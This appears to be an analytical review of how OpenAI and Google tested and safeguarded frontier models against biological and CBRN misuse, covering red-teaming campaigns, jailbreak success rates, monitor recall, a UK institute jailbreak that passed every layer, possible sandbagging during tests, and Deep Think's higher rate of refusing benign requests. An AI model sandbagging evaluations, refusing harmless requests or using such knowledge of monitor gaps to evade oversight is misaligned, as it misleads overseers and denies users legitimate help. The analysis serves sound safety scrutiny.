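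The interval excludes 50 percent, so the preference is probably real, but it is modest. OpenAI reports an effect size (Cohen's h) of 0.40, which compares GPT-5's 60 percent with o3's 40 percent. Against an even split, the effect is half as large:

h = 2 × arcsin(√0.60) − 2 × arcsin(√0.50) = 0.20

An effect of 0.2 is small by convention. A red teamer's preference also can't show whether either answer was safe, since they have to choose one even when both are harmless or both are dangerous.

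The second campaign addressed that problem by asking red teamers to score as high as possible on ten rubrics for weapons-related information. GPT-5 and o3 had similar score distributions, though o3 often disclosed slightly more. GPT-5 therefore appears a little safer than o3 when someone is trying to extract information, but the gain is smaller than in the refusal tests.

For the third campaign, which targeted the API, OpenAI hired 19 people with PhDs in biology. About half had experience attacking its models, and the others had backgrounds in computational biology. They had ten days and shared their discoveries in a chat channel. In about 380 hours of work, they reported 46 potential jailbreaks. Most of the reports contained some forbidden content, but OpenAI judged only 3 specific and actionable enough to be of practical use in developing a weapon.

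That is one practically useful result for every 127 hours, a substantial cost for people with doctorates and colleagues to help them. OpenAI adds that the monitor would have blocked all three. Three cases are too few to say much about the monitor, though. If it caught only 83.8 percent of such content, its recall on Agent's hard test set, it would still block three out of three more than half the time:

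P = 0.838³ = 0.59

Gray Swan, which runs an online arena for attacking AI models, provided a much larger sample. Its participants made 28,367 attempts on the ten rubrics and submitted 277 successful jailbreaks (0.98 percent). OpenAI sorted the 277 into six groups and reviewed ten from each. The monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60, and OpenAI attributes the other two to errors in its grading rubrics rather than dangerous answers.

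If both of those really were grading errors, the monitor missed none of the 58 real jailbreaks. For a random sample of that size, the highest miss rate consistent with the result at 95 percent confidence would be:

Upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/58) = 5.0%

About 14 of the 277 could then have got through. An attacker would care about the most successful kind of jailbreak rather than the average, but the limit for any single group is weaker, because safeguards that blocked ten out of ten could still have a miss rate of up to 26 percent.

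Gray Swan's participants also tested the system with its blocks in place and were blocked once every four messages on average. They needed about 102 attempts for each successful jailbreak. If each attempt were a single message, an attacker would trigger about 25 blocks before succeeding once, and that success would still have to pass the monitor. OpenAI would have many chances to notice the attacker if it were counting that user's blocks. In the API, this may depend on whether the developer has supplied a safety_identifier.

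FAR.AI spent 80 hours over one week attacking GPT-5 through the API, twice as long as it had spent on Agent. It found several partial vulnerabilities and one possible attack that got past the monitoring system but made the model's answers substantially worse. It found no method that defeated every layer and preserved the quality of the answers. FAR.AI thought the monitor and some of the model's refusals improved on earlier systems, but also identified brittle components. OpenAI said it was fixing some of the weaknesses and that its discussion of remaining risks covered any it had not addressed. That discussion contains only general categories, such as unclear policy boundaries and the difficulty of telling developers from their users, so readers can't tell which of the weaknesses FAR.AI found were still unfixed.

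### One attack past every layer

The UK AI Security Institute found the most serious problem. It developed several jailbreaks that overcame GPT-5's refusals without making the model less capable. The monitor flagged the output from most of them, but one got past every layer, and OpenAI was still patching that one when it published the system card on launch day.

OpenAI nevertheless repeated its claim that users "cannot cause severe harm" through the routes in its threat model. It argues that developing the institute's attack would have triggered numerous flags and eventually a ban, so the claim can hold only if enforcement works. Although the institute knew how the monitor worked and what its policy was, the finding shows that the filters alone could not support the claim at launch.

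In September, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) gave a fuller account of the collaboration, which had begun in May and continued through both launches, with meetings about once a week. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing its products and to others by correcting how it enforced its policy. It also trained its classifiers further and tested the improved monitoring system against the universal jailbreaks that UK AISI had found.

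If the extra training came after the tests for Agent, the recall and precision figures that OpenAI reprinted in August describe an older system than the one protecting GPT-5 by September. The newer system was probably better, but OpenAI published no scores from its measurements.

The September post also says that the biological safeguards went through more than 5,000 hours of testing. According to the GPT-5 system card, that total covers all of the red teaming by more than 400 outside testers, including work on violent attacks and on malicious instructions hidden in web pages. OpenAI reports far fewer hours specifically for biology, about 380 for the API experts and 80 for FAR.AI, although it gives no totals for the other biological campaigns.

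The two government institutes published much less. The British AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the institute in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of the safeguards. The institute says it aims to inform governments about AI's risks and help developers strengthen their systems, and it refers readers to the companies for the results. *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), published by the standards agency NIST, gives a similar account of CAISI, the US institute. It emphasizes security problems and malicious hackers and does not mention biology.

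The institutes' statements confirm the collaboration and the unusually deep access. But the public learned of the number of reports, the severity of the flaws and the UK institute's favorable view of the final safeguards through OpenAI. CAISI also evaluated GPT-5's biological capabilities and safeguards, but OpenAI's system card contains none of CAISI's findings.

### A model without a monitor

Earlier in August, OpenAI had released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that anyone can download. OpenAI can't monitor or ban someone running a copy on their own computer, and that person can train away the refusals. The case for release therefore had to rest on how dangerous someone could make the models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained gpt-oss on tasks related to creating biological threats, with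 access to web browsing. This was a demanding test, because few attackers could match OpenAI's training methods, and the resulting model still performed worse than o3. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the larger model did not reach High, and that on most biology tests another open-weight model already scored at or near its level. But the comparison with o3 suggests that the margin below High was thin. SecureBio found o3 about as capable as gpt-5-thinking, which OpenAI treated as High when it released GPT-5 later that month. A precautionary standard would seem more important for gpt-oss than for GPT-5, since OpenAI can withdraw or repair GPT-5 but can't recall downloaded weights.

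OpenAI's case for gpt-oss thus depended partly on its decision not to treat o3 as High. If it had, a score below o3's would not have been enough to place gpt-oss under the threshold.

### The same safeguards in 2026

OpenAI kept both the precautionary rating and the basic design for its later models. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published in March, it continued to treat its newest reasoning model as High in biology and referred readers to the GPT-5 card for a description of the safeguards. In September it released GPT-6 Astra, which it rated Critical in cybersecurity but still High in biology. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives thresholds for the biology tests, so outsiders can finally see what results OpenAI associates with High:

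| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |

Astra exceeded the thresholds on three of four tests, including TroubleshootingBench, which is not in the table, and fell short only on ProtocolQA. OpenAI may retire two of the tests because they may no longer distinguish between models. It still calls the High rating precautionary and says that laboratory studies of uplift could change the rating. By these thresholds, o3 and gpt-5-thinking would both have passed only the virology test among the three in the table.

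The tacit knowledge result depends on how OpenAI treats refusals. The two scores correspond to 38 and 54 correct answers out of 60, and the difference of 16 comes from questions that Astra refused or answered only partly. It got 38 of the other 44 right, or 86 percent. If it had done equally well on the 16, its score would have been above the threshold. Counting every refusal as a success is cautious but less informative than testing a version that doesn't refuse.

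OpenAI also used automated attackers to train Astra to resist jailbreaks, and included biological prompts in its tests of that training. It now claims less for its safeguards than it did in 2025, when it said that users could not cause severe harm through the routes it had considered. For Astra, it says that it relies on "refusals, blocks, and bans to create meaningful friction" in products open to the general public. It is less concerned about a single answer getting past one layer, because it thinks an attacker would need repeated, tailored help with many steps. The newer claim is more defensible, and it fits the UK institute's finding that a complete bypass was possible but likely to attract attention.

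Access for scientists has developed separately. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* dates the Rosalind Biodefense programme to May 2026. When it announced the programme, OpenAI also extended access to its life sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, to selected US government and allied partners. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is using OpenAI's tools to research medical countermeasures, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations is receiving access for its work to speed up vaccine development.

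## Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Think: an early warning in place of a designation

Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on 1 August 2025, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent and six days before it released GPT-5. OpenAI treated both of its models as High without claiming to have proof. Google announced that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, the warning level below the Critical Capability Level (CCL). It left open whether the model had also reached the CCL, and did not classify it at that level. In June, Google had found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model from which users turn on Deep Think, had reached neither threshold.

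### Three weeks without a model card

Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March without a model card, the document summarizing how it built and tested a model. In *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) compared this release with promises Google had made at the White House in 2023, under a G7 code of conduct later that year and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. A Google spokesperson replied that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".

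Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), published on 16 April, lists Frontier Safety Framework evaluations among the tests that informed the release but gives no results for them, in biology or any other area. Google promised a separate report on dangerous capabilities "soon".

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, called the document "meager". According to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025), he thought Google either hadn't finished its safety tests or had decided to withhold the results until it released the model to everyone. Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate" and said it would publish a fuller report once per model family.

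Google published the biological findings in June, in the technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025). It may well have done the tests on time, but for almost three months nobody outside the company could check what it had concluded about a model it was already promoting to American students.

The dispute resumed in August, when the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter, covered in Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). Google DeepMind told TIME that it was fulfilling its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute was among the model's testers. But Google also said that the institute received the model only after the March release, so its work could not have informed the decision to release it.

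### How Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google used two kinds of internal test. The first consisted of published multiple-choice questions, including an early version of SecureBio's virology test, three sets from FutureHouse and a set about biology and chemistry called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Google shuffled the answer options over 100 runs and averaged the scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than the best earlier Gemini model on every set.

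Google's report describes the knowledge these questions test as "necessary, but not sufficient" for causing severe harm. A low score is therefore reassuring. As scores rise, the questions become less useful for judging whether a model could help cause such harm, and the verdict depends more on the second kind of test.

For that test, specialists asked the model open-ended questions about separate steps of a longer process, varying the type of attacker, the equipment and the intended harm. They judged how accurate, complete and usable the answers were. The questions covered biological, radiological and nuclear topics. Google had no internal test of this kind for chemistry and left that subject to outside testers.

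The specialists found that the model gave accurate, detailed answers that might lower barriers for low-resourced actors at several stages. It offered "incremental uplift" over searching the web. Google still concluded that the model had not reached the CCL, because it did not consistently or completely get people through the key bottlenecks.

Google added that users could already get much of this material from Gemini 2.0. This argument is weak because the CCL's baseline is a person without generative AI, so help that Gemini 2.0 already provided counts in full. The argument about bottlenecks is more relevant, but Google published no scores or example answers from the open-ended test, so outsiders can't judge how close the model came.

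Google also paid outside groups to test a May preview of the model for several weeks, using methods they chose themselves. In the chemical and biological exercise, experts in subjects such as biology, chemistry and logistics played malicious actors with a fixed mission, limited resources and a deadline. They used the model's answers to draw up a plan, which was graded for scientific and logistical feasibility. The model often gave accurate information about experiments and problem solving, but the testers found the steps it gave too broad to enable an attacker.

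Including logistics makes this exercise more realistic than a quiz. But it is unclear whether the steps were so broad because the model lacked the details or because it withheld them. The testers could turn off the safety filters, as any developer could in AI Studio, Google's tool for building with its models. They couldn't turn off the refusal training, and Google doesn't mention giving them a helpful-only version. The testers also never saw the final version of the model.

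### What the August alert meant

Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), which included the CBRN findings, on launch day. The card states that the model "has reached the early warning alert threshold", that "further study is required" on the CCL, and that Google "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the CCL. These statements are consistent because the first concerns the alert threshold and the other two concern the CCL.

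| | Gemini 2.5 Pro, June | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CBRN alert threshold | not reached | reached |
| CBRN uplift CCL | not reached | undetermined, not ruled out |
| Cyber uplift alert threshold | reached | reached |
| Cyber uplift CCL | not reached | not reached |

The cybersecurity rows show that an alert does not mean a model has reached the CCL. Both models set off the cybersecurity alert, yet Google was confident that neither had reached the corresponding CCL. For CBRN, there was also an alert, but Google lacked that confidence. The Decoder's headline, *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks*, kept to Google's wording.

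In June, Gemini 2.5 Pro was below the CBRN alert threshold, so Google predicted that no model developed before the next regular round of tests was likely to reach the CCL. About six weeks later, Google couldn't rule out that Deep Think had reached it.

Deep Think may have been much more capable than Gemini 2.5 Pro. It explores many ideas in parallel and spends longer on each problem, and Google retested it in full because of "exceptional differences" from the older model. But Google also tested Deep Think more thoroughly. The main evidence for the alert came from an in-depth exercise with experts, which the June report does not describe for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the same experts had examined Gemini 2.5 Pro, the alert might have been triggered then. Google could have distinguished between these explanations by running the exercise on both models.

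Google left the CCL question open in the card and did not revise the card over the following year. In summer 2026, *Model cards*, Google DeepMind's index of these documents, still listed it as last updated on 1 August 2025.

### Substantial help with some steps

The expert exercise involved eight specialists from inside Google and seven from outside. They worked through selected scenarios, covering everything a low-resourced actor would need for an attack. Google then asked them how much the model would raise a motivated attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save.

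The experts disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed without the model, but they estimated that the model gave "substantial uplift" over web searches in some parts of the process. Google published none of their estimates, so readers cannot tell how large the uplift was or how closely the 15 experts agreed.

Deep Think scored higher than earlier Gemini models on all the multiple-choice sets, and its open-ended answers were often more detailed and sometimes more accurate. Like Gemini 2.5 Pro, it did not consistently help users past every bottleneck. Outside testers reported similar interim results, with better planning and some answers specific enough to act on, but also errors that only an expert would notice. These errors would probably hinder novices most, because they couldn't tell which instructions to distrust.

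Google emphasizes bottlenecks because an attacker has to complete every step. In an invented example, an attack has two easier steps, each with a 60 percent chance of success, and two hard ones, each with a 10 percent chance. If the chances are independent, the overall probability is:

P = 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0036

A model that raised the chance of each easier step to 90 percent would increase the total to 0.0081, a little more than double the original figure, while one that raised each hard step to 40 percent would increase it to 0.0576, or 16 times the original. Help with bottlenecks matters much more because there is more room for improvement. But help with the easier steps still adds risk unless a bottleneck is impassable, and the CCL requires only a "substantial increase" in the ability to cause mass casualties. A doubling might qualify, but Google doesn't say how large an increase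 it has in mind.

The tests had other limits. Google used a preliminary version of Deep Think that differed slightly from the released product, though it thought the differences were unimportant. It ran the tests without the new safeguards, as it should when measuring capability, but doesn't say whether the CBRN testers could use web search, which the released product uses automatically. This could matter because SecureBio had found that search accounted for most of ChatGPT Agent's advantage over o3. Google added that a real attack would still require restricted materials, specialized skills and considerable luck.

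### What Google had to do after the alert

Google did more after an alert than the version of the Frontier Safety Framework then in force required. The framework required Google DeepMind to assess the risk and get a response plan approved by a governance body, such as its Responsibility and Safety Council. The plan could range from extra testing to a halt in deployment. After the cybersecurity alert for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, Google planned to test more often and speed up work on safeguards.

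The framework required a safety case, the argument that safeguards have reduced the risk far enough, only for a model that had reached a CCL. It had no explicit rule for a model that might have reached one. Google prepared a safety case for Deep Think anyway, and the council reviewed it before launch. Google describes this as following the framework, but on a literal reading the framework did not require it.

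This was a sensible way to deal with the uncertainty. If Google had waited for a final conclusion before applying safeguards, it would have released a possibly dangerous model without them. Google did not publish the safety case or the threat models behind it. It reasonably withheld the threat models to prevent misuse, but it could still have published the safety case's main claims and the strength of the evidence for each, as OpenAI did in part for ChatGPT Agent.

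The framework also committed Google to informing governments, but only about a model that had reached a CCL and posed an "unmitigated and material risk". The commitment did not apply to Deep Think because Google had not decided whether the model had reached the CCL, and believed its safeguards addressed the risk.

### The safeguards Google names

Google lists the same general training methods and product filters for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Think. It added measures to Deep Think in response to the CBRN findings. The table shows what it published about each.

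| Safeguard | Models | Mechanism published | Test published | Number published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filtering of training data | both | one sentence | no | no |
| Conditional pre-training | both | name only | no | no |
| Supervised fine-tuning | both | yes, in outline | general safety only | none for biology |
| Reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback | both | yes, in some detail | general safety only | none for biology |
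| Written safety policies | both | six categories of harmful content | general safety only | none for biology |
| Product safety filters | both | name only | no | no |
| Model-level and system-level interventions against CBRN help | Deep Think | purpose only | red teaming, no results | no |
| Usage monitoring | Deep Think | yes, in outline | no | no |
| Account enforcement | Deep Think | yes, in outline | no | no |
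| Limits on access and use | Deep Think | yes, in outline | no | no daily limit given |
| Protection of the weights | Deep Think | security level only | no | RAND Level 2 |

Google documents its training methods in more detail than its other safeguards. For supervised fine-tuning, it collects prompts that might produce harmful answers, and corrects the answers when the model breaks a policy or refuses unnecessarily. In reinforcement learning, two models grade Gemini's answers, one trained on people's preferences and the other following a written rubric, and Gemini learns to produce answers that score well. Google also filters the training data for its "strictest policies", but doesn't say whether this removes any dangerous biological information.

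None of the six policy categories is specific to biological weapons. The closest is dangerous content, which includes instructions for causing real-world harm but also the promotion of suicide. Google tested this category with automated red teaming, in which other Gemini models try to provoke bad answers and learn from their successes. The violation rate was 24.3 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, down from 43.5 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to the technical report. The rate looks high because the attacking models were optimizing for failures, and it doesn't measure how often the model would give dangerous help with biology.

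Google says that Deep Think's interventions prevent the model from materially assisting a CBRN attack, and that it can update them quickly when it discovers a new kind of misuse. Google doesn't describe anything like OpenAI's topical classifier or reasoning monitor. Some of the interventions apparently operate during the conversation, because Google mentions improving its "realtime" mitigations. But it doesn't say whether a separate model reads the user's message or the answer, what policy such a model would apply, or how often it would be wrong.

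The monitoring Google does describe works offline, after the user has received an answer. An automated system flags possible misuse, and people, including CBRN specialists, examine the flagged prompts and answers. If they confirm egregious misuse, Google may disable the account. Like Anthropic's checks on past conversations, the automated system can be slower and more powerful than a live filter, but its value depends on catching an attacker before they have collected enough answers.

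Like OpenAI and Anthropic, Google assumes that an attacker would need many interactions over a long period, which would leave time to catch them. Usage limits help by slowing attackers down. If Deep Think allowed ten prompts a day, an attacker who needed 300 would take a month with one account, which should be long enough for a human review, but only three days with ten accounts. Google said in *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* (2025) that subscribers would get a fixed number of prompts a day, but did not say how many, how quickly reviewers act, or whether they can link several accounts to one person.

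The price of Deep Think should discourage casual misuse, but not a serious attacker. Only subscribers to Google AI Ultra could use the model at launch. Willison (2025), in *Deep Think in the Gemini app*, gave the cost as $250 a month, so ten accounts would cost $2,500 a month. Google planned to offer the model to trusted testers through its API in the following weeks. Android Central's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think is finally heading to Google AI Ultra users* reported that, after announcing Deep Think in May, Google first gave it to a small group of testers while it ran more safety checks.

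Google says that its red teams continually test the safeguards, including against universal jailbreaks and jailbreaks that work only for a particular request. Red teaming also contributed to the safety case. But Google does not report the number of testers, hours, attempts or successful attacks. OpenAI's results for ChatGPT Agent included seven universal attacks and a monitor that missed about one in six hard examples. Those results were unfavorable, but they gave outsiders something to assess. Outsiders cannot tell from Google's documents whether Deep Think's safeguards are better or worse than Agent's.

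### More refusals of harmless requests

Google does publish one cost of making Deep Think safer. In its launch post, it acknowledged that the model had "a higher tendency to refuse benign requests" than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The card gives the results of automated tests of general content safety, as changes from the older model:

| Test | Change from Gemini 2.5 Pro | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy violations, text | −16.3% | safer |
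| Policy violations, several languages | −1.0% | slightly safer |
| Policy violations, questions about images | +2.1% | slightly less safe, but no egregious cases |
| Tone of refusals | +16.3% | better |
| Following instructions while remaining safe | −9.9% | worse |

Google counts unnecessary refusals as failures to follow instructions, so they appear in the last row. The figures are absolute changes, so a score of 80 percent, for example, would have fallen to 70.1 percent. Because the test measures instruction following more broadly and Google doesn't publish the scores behind the change, the drop is not a refusal rate.

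The drop also reversed some recent progress. Google had found that its Gemini 2.0 models refused too many harmless requests and trained the 2.5 family to refuse fewer. In June, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 14.8 percent higher than Gemini 1.5 Pro for helpfulness and instruction following, but Google has since changed its tests, so that gain isn't directly comparable with the drop. Even in June, Google listed over-refusal as one of the model's main safety limitations and admitted that its refusals could sound "preachy".

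How much the biological safeguards contributed to Deep Think's extra refusals is unclear, because Google does not break down the result by subject or say whether the CBRN interventions were active during the tests. A separate score for harmless biology questions would have shown whether a biology student would have met most of the new refusals or noticed no difference.

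## Gemini 3 Pro: a separate safety report

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 with a stand-alone report on severe risks. For the Gemini 2.5 models, it had spread this information across a technical report and model cards. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had reached neither the CCL for CBRN weapons nor the lower alert threshold. Deep Think had reached that threshold in August, and Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on some biology tests. Google had changed its definition of the CCL between the two releases.

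### A threshold based on expected harm

The new definition comes from Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025), dated 22 September. A model now reaches CBRN uplift 1 if the uplift it gives to "low to medium resourced actors" in Google's reference scenarios results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". The old definition covered only low-resourced actors and required a model to substantially increase their ability to cause mass casualties. The baseline is still a person without generative AI.

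Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, wrote that Google had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance and mitigation. Adding medium-resourced actors makes the CBRN definition broader, but the expected-harm condition can make it narrower. In an invented example, someone attempts an attack once every five years, a successful attack would kill 10,000 people, and a model raises the chance of success from 1 to 2 percent:

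Additional expected harm = attempts per year × increase in chance of success × deaths per success = 0.2 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 20 deaths per year

The model has doubled the attacker's chance of success, which might have satisfied the old definition. Whether it satisfies the new one depends on what "severe scale" refers to. It could be the average of 20 deaths a year, or the additional 1-in-500 chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000. Google doesn't give a figure for either.

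Expected harm is sensible to measure, because a capability that attackers are unlikely to use successfully does little damage. But it depends on how often people attempt attacks and how many people the attacks would kill, and Google concedes that its harm estimates are highly uncertain because there is little historical data. Outsiders can check claims about what a model can do more easily than estimates of expected harm.

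The September framework also includes Google's criteria for acceptable risk. A model that has reached no CCL meets them automatically. For a model that has reached one, Google may consider whether rivals offer similar capabilities with weaker safeguards, since its own release would then add little risk. This is reasonable for a single release, but if every company applied the same reasoning, safeguards across the industry could fall to the level of the least careful developer.

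### From a scenario to a verdict

The Gemini 3 Pro report explains how Google gets from a possible attack to a decision about a model. For CBRN, the reasoning has four steps:

1. Google looks for scenarios in which the model could plausibly give an attacker meaningful uplift. It uses public literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own specialists' judgement, and roughly estimates the harm in each scenario to decide which ones to prioritize.
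2. It defines the CCL as the minimum set of capabilities that a model would need to cause severe harm in these ways.
3. It tests the model for those capabilities and checks the results against the alert threshold.
4. Experts consider all the results together and decide whether they can rule out additional expected harm on a severe scale.

Suppose one scenario requires a person with modest resources to complete a difficult stage of laboratory work. An expert asks the model for help with that stage and compares its answers with what the internet alone provides. If the model saves an afternoon of reading but leaves out details the person would need, the uplift for that stage is small. The experts then judge whether the gains across all the stages would make severe harm more likely.

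Outsiders can follow this reasoning but can't check it, because Google published neither the scenarios nor its harm estimates. Google also doesn't say what results would have reached the CBRN alert threshold. The report gives more detail on cybersecurity. Gemini 3 Pro exceeded that alert threshold by solving 11 of 12 hard challenges, but it solved none of 13 more realistic ones from start to finish, which Google took as confirmation that the model was below the CCL. Google could probably have published the alert threshold for a multiple-choice biology test without helping an attacker.

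### What the CBRN tests found

Google DeepMind used multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions and red teaming by experts, and also considered evidence from outside groups.

| Test | Compared with | Result for Gemini 3 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LAB-Bench, multiple-choice biology questions | earlier Gemini models | significantly better, with a notable gain over Deep Think on one part, Cloning Scenarios |
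| SecureBio's virology test, multiple choice | earlier Gemini models | no significant change |
| Open-ended questions | information on the web | accurate, but little that was new and too little detail to act on |
| Expert red teaming | a summary of what the internet alone provides | minimal uplift in all four CBRN domains |
| Outside red teaming, chemical and biological | open sources | may save time for trained users, with little or even negative value for others |
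| Outside tests, radiological and nuclear | a scale from minimal to catastrophic | "moderate" potential for misuse, but no significant uplift |

Google charts several Gemini models' scores on external multiple-choice tests but again treats them only as indirect signals, so its conclusion depended more on the experts. They found that Gemini 3 Pro mainly saved time by summarizing public information. Its answers to nuclear questions were generally accurate and actionable but contained little that was not already on the web.

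The time the model saves trained users is relevant to the threshold because the CCL refers to resources, not training. Google judged these savings insufficient to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale, but it doesn't say how much time the model saved.

As with Gemini 2.5 Pro, it is unclear whether the model lacked the missing details or withheld them, because Google doesn't say whether the CBRN testers used a helpful-only version.

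Google also cites preliminary results from a trial by Panoplia Laboratories in support of its conclusion, but doesn't report them. The Frontier Model Forum coordinated and helped to fund the trial, which randomly assigned novices to use either language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, or only the internet, and measured how well they carried out physical laboratory tasks. This tests uplift much more directly than a quiz does. But even a finding of no uplift would be weaker evidence about Gemini 3 Pro, which is a newer model.

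Most of the CBRN evidence comes from an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro. Google's general capability tests showed no material change in the final version, and limited additional CBRN testing gave it no reason to repeat the full assessment.

Another uncertainty is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms when it detects a test. Google ran automated checks for this in every domain and found no cases. It manually reviewed transcripts only from its tests of AI research and misalignment, and found subtle signs that the model had detected an artificial environment. This doesn't show that Gemini 3 Pro sandbagged in the CBRN tests, but manually reviewing the CBRN transcripts too would have made the result more convincing.

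### Why the alert went away

Google DeepMind attributes the change since Deep Think to the updated framework, which it describes as "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". The company doesn't describe the later analysis that placed Deep Think below the CCL, or say whether that analysis used the old or new definition.

The new threshold may not be the only reason for Gemini 3 Pro's lower status. The experts who examined Deep Think found substantial uplift over web searches in parts of the process, while those who tested Gemini 3 Pro found minimal uplift. Gemini 3 Pro may have been less helpful with these tasks, despite its better LAB-Bench results, or the two groups may have applied different standards. Deep Think also spends longer on each problem, which could have produced better answers. Google could have settled much of this by assessing both models against both thresholds.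 Without that comparison, the lower status is not evidence that Gemini 3 Pro is safer than Deep Think.

### Thin evidence about the safeguards

Google launched Gemini 3 Pro with CBRN safeguards as a precaution but gives little detail about them. It says the guardrails "may include" filters on users' queries, fine-tuning and processing of inputs, but doesn't specify which of these the model has.

| Safeguard | What Google describes | Testing it reports | What it only asserts |
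| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning | training answers to follow safety guidelines | no CBRN results | that it reduces the risk of harmful answers |
| Query filters and input processing | their general purpose | no CBRN results | that they reduce the risk of harmful answers |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | unspecified "measures" | continual internal and external red teaming, no results | that red teamers' feedback improves the safeguards |
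| Protection of the weights | types of control, such as access management and physical security | red teaming, no results | that the protection is robust |

The report is more specific about which answers Google wants to prevent. An answer is unacceptable if it gives concrete help with an attack, and acceptable if it is abstract, generic or easy to find in a textbook. Google also allows requests for educational, research or defensive purposes. Its examples of acceptable requests are all about cybersecurity, so they don't show how Google treats a biologist's legitimate request for concrete help.

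Google DeepMind claims that its cybersecurity safeguards substantially reduce the risk, but it makes no such claim about its CBRN safeguards. Its framework didn't require one, because the model had not reached the CCL. For Deep Think, Google had prepared a safety case and described usage monitoring, account enforcement and usage limits. It doesn't mention any of these in the Gemini 3 Pro report, although it may still have used them. The new report explains Google's capability tests better than the Deep Think card did, but gives less information about its safeguards against biological misuse.

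### Gemini 3.1 Pro and a lower tier of risk

Google tested its next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro (released in February 2026), mainly in Deep Think mode. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), the model was again below the CBRN alert threshold, but it could provide "highly accurate and actionable information", whereas Gemini 3 Pro's information had been accurate and "occasionally actionable". The information was still not novel, complete or detailed enough at critical stages to reach the CCL.

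This result makes it less likely that Gemini 3 Pro avoided the alert only because it spent less time on each problem. Its successor spent more time and gave actionable answers, but didn't set off the alert. The first Deep Think had set it off under the old framework. The most likely explanation is that Google's new alert threshold is higher. The card contains no CBRN scores to test this, and it refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report for details of the safeguards. In July, that was still the only safety report listed on Google DeepMind's frontier safety page.

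In April, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) added a lower tier of risk, the Tracked Capability Level, for models whose uplift creates a material risk of CBRN attacks causing significant but not severe harm. Google has to assess the risk that remains after safeguards when a model reaches either level, but the framework requires a safety case only for a CCL. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new tier because earlier versions tied required safeguards mainly to severe harm. The tier also partly compensates for a higher CBRN alert threshold, because a model could now trigger formal duties before it came close to the CCL.

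Version 3.1 also raised the recommended security for models at the CBRN CCL to cover insiders and well-resourced criminals or other non-state attackers. But it explicitly lets Google respond to an alert by changing the alert threshold if the model is still far from the CCL and its risk remains acceptable. This would be a sensible way to correct an overly sensitive threshold, but outsiders could only judge the change if Google published the old and new thresholds.

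### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and at first offered it only to trusted cybersecurity partners. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* attributes this restriction to the model's cybersecurity abilities, not to biology. Google made the model widely available about two weeks later.

Argon's biological status is closer to Deep Think's than to the Gemini 3 models'. thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes Google as saying that it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" CBRN uplift 1 for biological information, where "unmitigated" means without safeguards. "Approaching" is weaker than Google's statement about Deep Think, which left open whether that model had already reached the CCL. But Google now uses a different definition, so the weaker wording doesn't mean Argon is less dangerous.

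Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on how well the safeguards cover CBRN requests and how well they resist jailbreaks aimed at chemical and biological harm. The Gemini 3 Pro report had no results of either kind. The new report also covers deliberate underperformance in the CBRN tests. This matters because, as thezvi notes, Argon is much more aware than earlier models that it is being tested.

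The safeguards in thezvi's summary include classifiers, probes of the model's internal activity and monitors that read its reasoning. After launch, Google looks for deliberate misuse and takes action against accounts. thezvi calls the description of the safeguards vague and finds many of the scores in the 217-page report hard to interpret.

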